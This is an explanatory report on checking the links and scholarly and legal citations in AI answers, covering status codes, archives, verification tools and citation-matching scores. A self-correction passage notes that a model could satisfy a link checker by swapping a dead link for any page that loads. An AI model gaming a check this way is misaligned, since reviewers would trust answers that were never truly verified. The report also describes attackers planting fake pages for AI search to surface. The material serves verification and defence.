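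If there is a server, the assistant sends it a HEAD request, which asks for a short description of the page without its text. If the server doesn't accept HEAD requests, the assistant sends a GET request, as a browser does, and receives the whole page. Either way, the reply starts with a three-digit *status code*. Codes in the 200s mean success, and most codes in the 300s redirect the assistant to another address. Codes in the 400s mean that the server won't or can't fulfil the request (404 is "not found"), and codes in the 500s mean that the server has a fault.

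The assistant should follow redirects and note where they end. If a ministry has moved its guidance, the redirect leads to the new address and the link is fine. But some sites redirect every missing page to their home page, so the request succeeds even though the guidance is gone.

A 404 error can mean that a page is gone or that it never existed. To find out which, the assistant can search the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. If the page once existed, the writer model probably had a real source, and the reviewer may still be able to read an old copy. If it never existed, the model probably made up the address, and the claim beside it needs another source.

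In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) put these steps into urlhealth, an 83-line Python tool. Its documentation on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, lists four verdicts: LIVE, DEAD, LIKELY_HALLUCINATED and UNKNOWN.

| Reply | Verdict of urlhealth | What the reply establishes |
|---|---|---|
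| 200 | LIVE | A server returned some page |
| 404, with an archived copy | DEAD | There is no page now, but the archive once saved something there |
| 404, without an archived copy | LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | There is no page now, and its past is unclear |
| 403 (forbidden) | UNKNOWN | The site is running but refuses the request |
| 429 (too many requests) | UNKNOWN | The program should try again later |
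| 410 (gone) | UNKNOWN | The owner has probably removed the page for good |
| No connection, including an unregistered domain | UNKNOWN | It depends on the cause |

The last two rows are too cautious. A 410 is at least as clear a sign as a 404 that a page is missing, so the assistant should search the archive in the same way. An unregistered domain is an even clearer sign, because the registry for each ending, such as .com, is a complete record of the names in use. A checking assistant should distinguish an unregistered domain from a slow or broken server and report that the site does not exist.

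### What a missing copy proves

The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy suggests that an address was invented but doesn't prove it. Rao and colleagues describe this error inconsistently. They call their counts of hallucinated addresses lower bounds, and at one point write that gaps in the archive can make hallucinated addresses look like dead pages. Elsewhere they note that a real page may have no copy because the archive never visited it.

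A gap in the archive can make a dead page look invented, but it can't make an invented address look like a dead page. That happens only if the archive saved something at the address, such as an error page. Other parts of the method lower the count of invented links. An invented address counts as live if the site returns 200 for everything, and is left out if the site returns 403. The total can therefore be too high or too low. For a reviewer looking at one flagged link, though, the main risk is that the page did exist.

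The size of that danger depends on two quantities. Let *h* be the share of invented addresses among the dead links, and let *c* be the share of dead real pages that the archive has saved. If the archive holds nothing for invented addresses, the probability that a dead link without a copy is invented is

> *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)).

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) gives a rough idea of *c*. It analyses 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In the ChatGPT conversations, 159,580 of the cited links also appeared in the search results that the model had received, so the model is very unlikely to have invented them. Of these links, 5,756 led to a 404 or 410 error, and the archive had copies of 2,566 (45%) of those pages.

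Amani and colleagues label the other 3,190 links, 2.00% of the total, as hallucinated. Only 0.97% of the links that ChatGPT gave without finding them in a search received that label. If the label identified invented links, these links should have received it more often than the rest. The most likely explanation is that many of the 3,190 links led to real pages that the archive had never saved.

If *c* is 45% and half of all dead links are invented, a dead link without a copy has a 65% chance of being invented. If only a tenth of dead links are invented, the chance is 17%. A model that copies its links from search results is probably closer to the second case, so labelling its dead links without copies "likely hallucinated" would usually be wrong.

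A few precautions reduce the error. The assistant can remove tracking tags from the end of an address, since the archive may hold the page only under the plain address. It can also search more than one archive. According to its PyPI page, *linkmend*, a tool for repairing websites, looks for saved copies in WebCite and archive.today as well as the Wayback Machine. The assistant can also check how well the archive covers the rest of the site, because a missing page means more if the archive holds hundreds of other pages from that site.

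### How many links fail

Rao and colleagues checked the links in stored answers from ten systems by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They called a link *non-resolving* if it returned an error code other than 403 or the connection failed. A non-resolving link was *stale* if the archive had a copy and *hallucinated* if it didn't. They report 53,090 links in total, but the counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger number may include links from other systems in the benchmark.

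Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table also includes three models released between February and May 2026, which Amani and colleagues tested.

| System | Links | No page, no archived copy | No page, archived copy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% | Rao and colleagues |
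| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% | Rao and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% | Rao and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | Rao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,790 | 1.8% | 1.0% | Amani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 526 | 0.2% | 0.6% | Amani and colleagues |
| Grok-4.3 | 4,364 | 0.1% | 0.4% | Amani and colleagues |

(The last three rows cover only links that also appeared in the model's search results. These models cited very few others.)

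The newer figures are much lower, but the two studies differ in their methods as well as in the age of the models. Amani and colleagues count a page as missing only if its link returns a 404 or 410 error. They could not classify 7% to 12% of links, including those with timeouts and server errors, which Rao and colleagues count as non-resolving. Amani and colleagues also took their questions from ordinary conversations, while DRBench's tasks require long research reports.

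The first two rows of the table describe *deep research* agents, which search the web in many steps before writing a report. Rao and colleagues pool them and conclude that such agents hallucinate links more often than models with ordinary search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the pooled links, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to addresses it has visited, but they could not confirm this from outside.

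Gaps in the archive affect the results for the two agents differently. If the archive holds 80% of real pages that are now dead, about half of the apparently hallucinated links from OpenAI's agent were real. If it holds 65%, all of them could have been real. Even if it holds only 45%, about 7% of the links from Google's agent would still be hallucinated.

None of the roughly 109 failed links from four of the OpenAI models with ordinary search were stale. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models wrote addresses without relying on their search results. That may be right, but a flaw in the archive lookup, such as tracking tags left in the addresses, would produce the same result.

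In a second test, Rao and colleagues asked three models from 2025 the 2,177 questions in ExpertQA, which experts in 32 fields wrote. Of the 168,021 links they collected, 8.2% did not resolve. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the links from each answer's search data, so the figures describe the pages the search tools supplied as much as the links a reader would see.

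The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied more between fields. It was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 5.3%. Rao and colleagues suggest that health organisations often revise and move their pages. That would make a dead link to real guidance more likely in the clinic manager's answer than in an answer about business.

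### Sending bad links back to the model

The model that writes an answer can also run a link checker on it before anyone reads it. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models 435 of the ExpertQA questions and let them call urlhealth on their own links, replace the ones that failed, and check again. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

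Those are large improvements, but urlhealth both guided the corrections and measured the result. A model could pass its check by replacing a dead link with any page that loads, relevant or not. A better test would also have had someone read the replacement pages.

urlhealth also returned UNKNOWN for 10% of all the links that Gemini proposed along the way, and for about 20% with each of the other two models. If an assistant displayed these links the same way as links that passed, the answer would look much better checked than it was.

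The procedure also needs a model that acts on the tool's results. In an earlier trial with gpt-5-nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers still failed. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already marked as bad, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction, and 48 hallucinated links remained. Simple software outside the model can prevent this by keeping a list of failed addresses and deleting them from the final answer.

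### Working pages that look broken

Many sites block automated requests to limit copying or traffic. On ExpertQA, 6.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links and 17.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's returned a 403 error. Most of these errors came from academic publishers and similar sites, such as ScienceDirect, MDPI and ResearchGate, so the share depends on the subject. It was 3% to 9% in law, depending on the model, and 21% to 25% in architecture.

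To check the links with UNKNOWN verdicts, Rao and colleagues used a program to open 600 of them in a real browser. A normal page loaded for 32% of them, and an access barrier, such as a paywall or a bot check, appeared for 57%. The other 11% were dead. Rao and colleagues add the first two groups and conclude that 89% were live or blocked.

A 403 doesn't justify flagging a link or passing it. In a browser, 16% of the 383 links in the sample that had returned a 403 showed the actual page, and 84% showed a barrier. A barrier shows that the site is running, but not that the page exists, because the site may put a barrier in front of every address, including one the model made up. The verdict should stay at "unknown" until the assistant finds the page another way, such as through a bibliographic database for a journal article.

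A 429 is easier to resolve, because the program has usually sent too many requests. In the same sample, 109 of the 110 links with this code opened normally in the browser. Most of them pointed to the discussion site Reddit, which supplied 18% of GPT-5.1's links on ExpertQA. Rao and colleagues counted every Reddit link as live after trying some by hand. Counting them all as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%, so a published rate of broken links means little unless readers know how the researchers counted blocked ones.

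The way a program fetches pages probably matters too. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions in May 2026. They checked the links with software that can run a page's scripts as a browser does, and they retried failed attempts. They counted 403 errors and timeouts as failures, yet 94% to 100% of the links from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models worked, including 100% for GPT-5.4, 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

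Paywalls let the assistant check only part of a source. A journal's page may show the title, authors and summary to everyone but reserve the article for subscribers. The assistant can confirm that the page exists and is the one the answer describes, and should report that it could not read the article. If the reviewer has a subscription, she can finish the check.

### Broken links that look fine

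Some sites return a 200 status code for a missing page while showing the reader "Page not found". Web developers call this a *soft 404*. An assistant that checks only the status code will accept every invented address on such a site. To detect the problem, it can request a second address on the same site that is certain not to exist, such as a long string of random letters. If the site returns the same page for both addresses, the 200 is no evidence that the first page exists. This test needs a GET request because the assistant has to compare the pages.

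The same link can also show different pages to different readers. The ministry may show most visitors a short public version of its guidance and logged-in staff the full text, or choose the language by the visitor's country. The assistant, running in a data centre abroad, may then see a different version from the one the clinic manager sees. It should say which version it saw, or run in her browser if she allows that.

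Pages also change over time. The Library of Congress (2022) quotes a 2014 Harvard Law Review article that separates *link rot*, where the address no longer returns anything, from *reference rot*, where the link may still work but the cited information has gone or changed. By 2014, half of the web addresses in US Supreme Court opinions from 1996 to 2013 had reference rot. A status check can't detect changed content on a page that still loads, but comparing the current page with an archived copy from around the date of the answer can, if one exists. An assistant should also record when it checked a link, and keep a copy of the page if the decision might need defending later.

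Finally, a link can work but lead to a page about something else. Onweller and colleagues had a language model judge whether each cited page was on the same topic as the claim. For the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, between 81% and 96% of pages were. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84%, 13 points below its score for working links. The judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, so it may have missed relevant material further down.

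An assistant can catch the most obvious mismatches by comparing the page's title with the words around the link. If the link reads "guidance on patient messaging" and the page is titled "Parking at our offices", the reviewer should see both. Checking whether a page on the right topic supports the claim requires reading the page.

### Impostor addresses

The most harmful links may be those that work but lead to sites owned by the wrong people. If a chatbot gives a false address for a bank's login page, it can send a customer to a site that steals passwords, and a status check will pass that site.

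In Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, a company that sells protection against such sites describes a test with models of the GPT-4.1 family. Its researchers asked where to log in to 50 well-known brands, with requests like those of a user who had lost a bookmark. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs as Scammers Exploit AI* (2025) relayed the results on 3 July 2025. The models suggested 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. (A *parked* domain has an owner but shows only a placeholder or advertisements.)

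Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models suggested it, so its numbers don't support its conclusion that the model was right two thirds of the time. If a model gave the right address for a bank nine times and a wrong one once, Netcraft would count one right domain and one wrong one. The risk of getting a wrong address in a single conversation could therefore be well below a third. The models are also more than a year old, and Netcraft doesn't say in its published account whether they could search the web.

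Even so, the test shows a weakness in checking links by status code. An unregistered domain produces a connection error, which urlhealth reports as UNKNOWN. A parked domain or an unrelated business's site usually returns a 200, which urlhealth reports as LIVE. It would probably have flagged few or none of the 33 wrong domains.

A link to an invented domain can also start passing the check while becoming more dangerous, because anyone can register a domain that a model tends to invent and put a page there. Unit 42 (2026), a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this *phantom squatting*, by analogy with the registration of invented package names. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes the same risk in code that loads scripts from an invented or expired domain, where whoever registers the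 domain controls what the program runs.

Live search doesn't remove the problem. Netcraft reports that when the search engine Perplexity was asked for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, it put a fake page at the top of its answer. Attackers also write pages for AI systems to find. In another case Netcraft describes, an attacker built a fake interface to the Solana cryptocurrency network that sent payments to the attacker's own account, then promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. At least five programmers copied the code into public projects.

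To check who controls a linked page, the assistant has to look at the *registrable domain*, the part of the address that someone registers. *ClaimMirage* (2026) explains that the owner of a registrable domain can normally create any subdomain in front of it. For example, the phishing address `paypal.com.loginasdfhk.com`, from *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), starts with PayPal's address, but its registrable domain is `loginasdfhk.com`. Other impostors misspell a brand's name or add a word to it, such as "login".

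The assistant can follow any redirects and compare the final registrable domain with the organisation's official domain. The official domain must come from a source that the writer model doesn't control, such as a government directory or the regulator's list of banks. A mismatch is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the link is fake, since many organisations use several domains. The registration date also helps, because a long-established bank is unlikely to have moved its login page to a week-old domain.

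A match isn't always enough either. The fake Wells Fargo page was on Google Sites, a free service where anyone can publish under Google's domain. Its registrable domain was old, well known and honestly registered, but wrong for a bank's login page. On shared services like this, the assistant needs to identify the account that published the page. If it can't, the verdict is "unknown".

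## Checking scholarly and legal citations

Unlike a link, a reference such as the Hale and Osei citation doesn't specify a server that can confirm it, so the assistant has to find a record that might be the paper and then decide whether it is the same paper. Most of the tools published in 2026 do this in much the same way, differing mainly in which fields they compare and how strictly.

### Splitting, searching and scoring

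The assistant starts by splitting the citation into authors, title, journal, volume, year and pages. Mistakes here make the later checks fail, because a search for half a title finds nothing. The risk is greatest when the references come from a PDF. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, measured this step for their checker, CiteTracer. Fixed rules read the author field correctly in 85.6% of references, and having a language model reread the same text raised this to 98.2%. A chatbot's answer is plain text and easier to split, but when a rater reviews a finished report, the references have to be extracted from a PDF.

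The program then searches for the title. Crossref, which registers DOIs for thousands of publishers, describes over 140 million works, and Semantic Scholar covers over 200 million papers. OpenAlex combines records from Crossref, the medical index PubMed, arXiv and other sources. Abbonato's tool, CheckIfExist, asks Crossref for its three best candidates and scores each of them. Its measure for titles, which several other tools share, is

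> similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − lev(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here lev(*a*, *b*) is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn title *a* into title *b*, and |*a*| is the length of *a*.

A 90% threshold for title similarity can accept the wrong study and reject the right one. Suppose an answer cites "Text reminders and attendance in outpatient clinics", which has 51 characters. If the database holds a different study, "Text reminders and attendance in inpatient clinics", that title is only three edits away, so the similarity is 1 − 3/51, or 94%. If the database holds the right paper under its full title, which ends in ": a randomised trial", the 20 missing characters lower the similarity to 72%.

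The program usually compares only authors' surnames, since one record may have "J. Hale" and another the full first name. The score is the share of surnames that match. If the program counts how many of the *cited* surnames are in the record, leaving real authors out of a citation doesn't lower its score.

The last step turns the separate scores into a verdict. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, use a weighted sum:

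> *S* = 0.60 *t* + 0.25 *a* + 0.15 *v*

The letters *t*, *a* and *v* stand for the similarity of title, authors and venue (the journal or conference), each scored out of 100. A reference with a score of 80 or more is "verified", one from 60 to 79 is "partial", and one below 60 is "likely hallucinated". If the citation gives no authors or no venue, the title's score replaces the missing one.

### A real title with the wrong authors

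A paper accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, credits "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning" to Sprague, Ye, Richardson and Durrett at EMNLP 2023. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, reports that the cited paper is real, but that Richardson did not write it, two of its authors are missing from the citation, and it appeared at ICLR 2024.

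The title scores 100. Three of the four cited surnames are in the record, so the authors score 75. If the venue scores 0, the total is 60 + 18.75 + 0 = 78.75, which is "partial". A faulty citation can score higher by leaving out the venue. If this one had named no conference, the title's 100 would have replaced the venue's 0, and the total of 93.75 would have made it "verified".

The table adds two invented cases, one faulty and one sound. The venue score of 50 for an abbreviated journal name is an assumption.

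| Citation | Title | Authors | Venue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real title and venue, every author invented | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Sound citation without its subtitle, journal name abbreviated | 72 | 100 | 50 | 75.7 |
| The MuSR citation | 100 | 75 | 0 | 78.8 |

With a threshold of 80, the program flags all three citations, including the sound one. With a threshold of 60, it flags none and misses both faulty citations. No threshold sorts all three correctly, because the sound citation scores between the two faulty ones.

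An exact title is also worth 60 points by itself, so a citation with a real title and an invented author list can never be rated "likely hallucinated", even if every other detail is wrong.

Neralla and colleagues tested their checker on 100 faulty references that the company GPTZero had found in NeurIPS 2025 papers. It scored 66 of them below 60 and another 28 between 60 and 80, so raising the threshold from 60 to 80 cuts the misses from 34 to 6. The 28 had an average title score of 93.6 and an average author score of 8.1, so most of them resemble the first row of the table. The test included no sound references, so the number of false alarms the higher threshold would add is unknown. Because an automatic checker had found all 100, the set probably leaves out the fakes that are hardest to find.

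A designer can avoid part of the trade-off by checking authors separately from the title. When the title matches by more than 80% but the authors by less than 90%, Abbonato's tool takes the gap between the author match and 100% and subtracts half of it from the title score. A citation with a real title and invented authors then drops to 50, before further penalties for each name that looks fabricated.

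Comparing authors helps only if the search finds the real paper. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) found nine references that combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine.

### What a DOI adds

If a citation includes a DOI, the assistant can look it up instead of searching. The lookup shows whether the DOI exists and, if it does, returns a single record with the title and authors that the publisher registered.

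But a model can attach a real identifier to the wrong paper. Ansari describes a NeurIPS reference to a paper on "few-shot learning", supposedly by Wang, Bommasani and three others. The arXiv number given leads to a real paper with a different title and authors. A reviewer who clicks the link sees a paper load and may stop checking. A mismatched identifier was the main fault in 4 of the 100 references and an additional fault in 29.

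The assistant should therefore search by identifier and by title, and compare the results. If both searches lead to the same record and the authors match, the reference passes the checks for existence and identity. If the DOI belongs to another paper but the title search finds the right one, the reviewer needs only the correct DOI. If the DOI belongs to another paper and no database has the title, the citation fails as it stands, and the work may be invented.

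If the DOI doesn't resolve but the title search succeeds, the assistant should check whether it extracted the DOI correctly before attributing the error to the writer model. The first version of İlter's study produced some false results because a rule copied DOIs together with some of the text after them.

Khajavi and colleagues send mismatched identifiers to a second language model, along with the citation, the record and the first model's verdict. Without this step, CiteCheck's macro-F1 score fell by 4 points.

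### Five tools and their tests

The tools define errors differently, so they would classify the MuSR citation differently. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, compare only titles, so their tool would pass it. They argue that citations usually give titles in full but abbreviate names and venues and often omit DOIs. CiteCheck's definitions make the MuSR citation a minor error, since the intended paper exists. CiteTracer's scheme has separate codes for wrong authors and a wrong venue. Under *CiteAudit*'s definition, the strictest, the whole reference is fake.

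The checkers also search differently. HalluCiteChecker works offline on stored copies of arXiv and two computer-science indexes, so an editor can check a confidential manuscript without uploading it. CiteAudit's checker first searches its stored references that it has already verified, then uses Google search, and finally visits Google Scholar and publishers' pages. CiteTracer starts with stored records, follows any link in the citation, queries eight scholarly databases, and then searches the web, stopping as soon as the evidence shows that the reference is sound.

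The table gives each tool's results. Abbonato published no accuracy test, so the figures for CheckIfExist and HalluCiteChecker come from an independent comparison, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, July 2026).

| Tool | How it decides | Test set | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Formulas for title and authors, with penalties | 104 references from three documents | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 |
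| HalluCiteChecker | Title similarity of at least 90% | The same 104 | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 |
| CiteCheck | A model scores agreement from 0 to 10 | 792 physics references, about two thirds of them altered by a model | F1 of 98.3 for invented papers, 81.7 for real papers with wrong details | F1 of 86.1 for sound references |
| CiteTracer | Rules for each field, then specialised models | 2,450 references, more than half of them altered by a model | 1,154 of 1,156 with a provable error | 58 of 1,023 |
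| CiteAudit's checker | A model compares the fields with what the search finds | 3,356 references from real papers | 444 of 467 | 149 of 2,889 |

Across its three severity classes, CiteCheck has little trouble detecting papers that don't exist and much more trouble with real papers cited with the wrong year or author. Its invented papers were probably easier to detect than ones that occur naturally, because the prompt that produced them asked for a made-up method name and two research areas that nobody has combined.

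CiteTracer comes closest to giving a proper "unknown" verdict. Its "potential" class covers nicknames such as "Kate" for "Katherine", blog posts and other sources outside the scholarly indexes, and details, such as page numbers, that are missing from every database. CiteTracer recognised 99.4% of the unrecorded details, while GPT-5.5, told to use the same classes, recognised only 3.9%. But Li and colleagues defined a detail as unrecorded if none of CiteTracer's databases held it, which gave their tool a considerable advantage on these details.

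The figures depend heavily on the test set. Hallucinator, one of the tools that Badalova and Mayr compared, caught 29 of their 33 faulty references (88%), but only 283 of 1,156 (24%) in the test by Li and colleagues. This is probably because Li and colleagues usually altered a single field, such as the year or the venue, while Hallucinator mainly checks title and authors.

### From the laboratory to real papers

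CiteAudit has two test sets. A model made one by altering real references in controlled ways. The team built the other by collecting references from real papers and checking them by hand. Comparing the two sets shows how much a laboratory result can mislead. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Checker | Fakes caught, laboratory | Fakes caught, real papers | Sound references flagged, laboratory | Sound references flagged, real papers |
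|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 0% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 72% | 17% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% |

In the laboratory, GPT-5.2 caught 2,284 of 2,500 fake references and flagged none of the 3,586 valid ones. On real papers, it caught 366 of 467 fakes but also flagged 1,379 of 2,889 valid references, so nearly four out of five of its flags were false alarms.

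CiteAudit nevertheless concludes that the artificial set represents real errors well. Its statistical evidence is that GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out the sound references, on which GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%. The artificial set may well imitate the fakes accurately, but its sound references are official database entries, which are much tidier than the references people write in their papers.

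Badalova and Mayr found a similar rate of false alarms in tools built to check references. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Hallucinator flagged 28 sound references, and HalRef flagged 53 and missed 9 faulty ones. Badalova and Mayr conclude that these tools are useful for a first screening but that none should decide a case. All five tools had a high rate of false alarms, but their ranking could change with other material, because the sample is small and 26 of the faulty references come from one document.

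Some of CheckIfExist's 34 may come from the way it combines databases. Its published pseudocode confirms an author only if Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex all list the name, and flags every other name as a suspected fabrication. If one database returns nothing, the program flags all the real authors, unless it handles empty replies separately.

A checker's own errors can make real references look fabricated. İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved, and took this as a sign of widespread fabrication. When he rechecked the 939 "phantom" references, he found that none was fabricated. He then read the references from the papers' source files instead of their PDFs and found 13 fabricated ones among the 9,012 that he could check, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which his first program had extracted no references.

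### Sound references that the databases don't hold

Software that works correctly can still raise a false alarm when a real source is missing from the database it searches. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older works. Many books have an ISBN but no DOI, so a library catalogue is a better place to check them. Ministry reports, theses and technical standards (*grey literature*) often appear only on the website of the body that issued them. An assistant that can tell books, reports and articles apart can choose the right place to check each one.

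Comparing titles can also fail when the model has translated one. If Lindqvist's article in the Norland Medical Review has a Norlandish title that the model translated, the two titles will share few characters and their similarity score will be close to zero, even though the article exists. A search by journal, year and page would find it.

New papers can be hard to check. A paper that appeared last week may not be in any index yet, and one that has moved from a preprint server to a journal may have two valid years, two valid venues and sometimes two valid titles. CiteAudit's rules allow for such differences in venue and year.

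Scholarly databases were not enough for CiteCheck, even in physics, where preprints make most papers easy to find. When the databases return no good match, CiteCheck searches the web, and its macro-F1 fell by 7 points when Khajavi and colleagues switched that search off. The extra searching takes time, most of it spent on invented references. Finding a candidate took 6.3 seconds on average for sound references and 13.0 seconds for invented ones. Either search would finish before a clinic manager reached the citation of Hale and Osei if she read every word, but not if she skimmed.

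The databases also contain false entries. One invented NeurIPS reference was to a computer-vision paper called "Neuralrgb-d". Ansari traced it to the first version of another paper, which had cited the same non-existent work and later corrected the error. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so an invented reference can get an entry there. Such an entry should not count as a pass. A publisher's page or a registered DOI is better evidence.

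When a title search finds nothing, the assistant can still look up the cited pages, as Castel did with the Federal Reporter. If a different article appears on the pages cited for the paper by Hale and Osei, the citation is wrong.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education research, applied a similar standard. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and the reference also contained demonstrably false details. It did not count an incomplete reference to a work that could be identified.

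### How many invented references reach print

The best counts come from studies in which people checked what the programs had flagged. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three major language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Title matching flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, and checking by hand confirmed an invented reference in 295 of them, or a tenth. There were 20 such papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had an invented reference. The true numbers are probably higher, because the program considered only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv.

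The program flagged a single reference in some papers, and 5% of these contained an invented reference. Among papers with four or more flags, 77% did. A single flag is often a reading error, but such errors rarely occur four times in one list. Counting flags doesn't help much with a chatbot's answer that has only two citations.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 faulty references in 53 of them, about 1%. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari classified 66 of the references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Two still contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname". He also reports that all 100 combined several kinds of deception, but his method made that result almost certain because he had assigned each reference a primary and a secondary category.

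For science as a whole, Badalova and Mayr summarise two much larger audits from 2026. One, published in *The Lancet*, checked about 97 million references with a DOI or PubMed number in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. The other audit counted titles it could not match and subtracted the share that was already unmatched before language models came into use. It estimated about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025 across four collections, including 0.27% of the references in the biomedical archive PubMed Central.

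The *Lancet* count amounts to about one fabricated reference in 24,000, while the estimate from unmatched titles amounts to about one in 370. The *Lancet* audit also covers earlier years, when fabrication was rarer, and leaves out references without an identifier, which are easier to invent. The other estimate includes any real works that have become harder to match since the baseline years. The evidence that fabrication has increased is much stronger than the evidence for how common it is.

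All these figures are for papers that authors and reviewers had already read. The share can be far higher in a chatbot's unedited answer. Abbonato cites findings from 6% to over 30%, though these are for models from 2024 or earlier.

Conferences began to penalise invented references in 2026. ICLR's chairs rejected 647 submissions without review for containing them, according to Li and colleagues, and ICML and the security conference ACM CCS announced similar policies. ACL found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. Badalova and Mayr also cite a report in *Nature* that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv.

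With penalties like these, a false alarm can damage someone's career. Sakai and colleagues argue against punishing authors for an invented reference alone, because those authors may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would rather give authors a checker to run before submitting. Li and colleagues, whose tool could do the screening, want a person to confirm every flag before an editor acts on it.

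### Court citations

A citation to an American court decision is easier to look up than one to a scientific paper, because the volume and page work like an address, as in the Holliday example. The assistant doesn't have to search by title, but it must allow for differences when it compares names. For example, "Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council, 467 U.S. 837" leads to a Supreme Court decision whose full title begins "Chevron U.S.A., Inc.".

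The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, has offered a public service for such lookups since 2024, based on its CourtListener collection of decisions. The service finds the citations in a text, standardises the abbreviations of the reporters (the printed series) and returns the matching cases. It also shows whether a citation has no match, has an unknown reporter or fits several cases.

A citation with no match may still refer to a real case that the collection lacks, unless the collection shows that a different decision fills the cited page. An unpublished decision may have no volume or page number, only a docket number or a number assigned by Westlaw or LexisNexis. To check it, the assistant needs access to the court's docket or to the database that assigned the number.

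English courts give many decisions a *neutral citation*, made up of the year, the court and a running number. The court is the source of the record, and the citation doesn't depend on any publisher.

A check of a legal citation also has to establish whether a later decision has changed the law. Chevron, decided in 1984, required judges to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024 in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. A model that cites Chevron as current law gives the correct name, volume and page, and may describe the 1984 decision accurately. The citation would pass checks for existence, identity and support, but a lawyer who relied on it would still lose the point.

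Lawyers check for this with a *citator*, a database of what happened to each decision afterwards. The two main American ones are Shepard's, on LexisNexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. A citator records whether a higher court affirmed or reversed the decision. It also lists the later decisions that cite it and notes whether each one followed it, distinguished it (found that it did not apply to the facts at hand), criticised it or overruled it. Both companies sell software that extracts every citation from a brief and runs it through the citator.

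A reviewer still needs to read a citator's warning to see which point of law it affects. KeyCite's red flag means that a decision is no longer good law for at least one of its points, but the AI answer may cite the decision for a different point. A decision with no warning may still be unreliable, because a new statute or a later ruling can undermine it without mentioning it.

Courts have also dealt with lawyers who misdescribed real cases. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 because 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief were invented. Most of the cases existed, so a lookup by volume and page would have found them. The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the invented quotations either.

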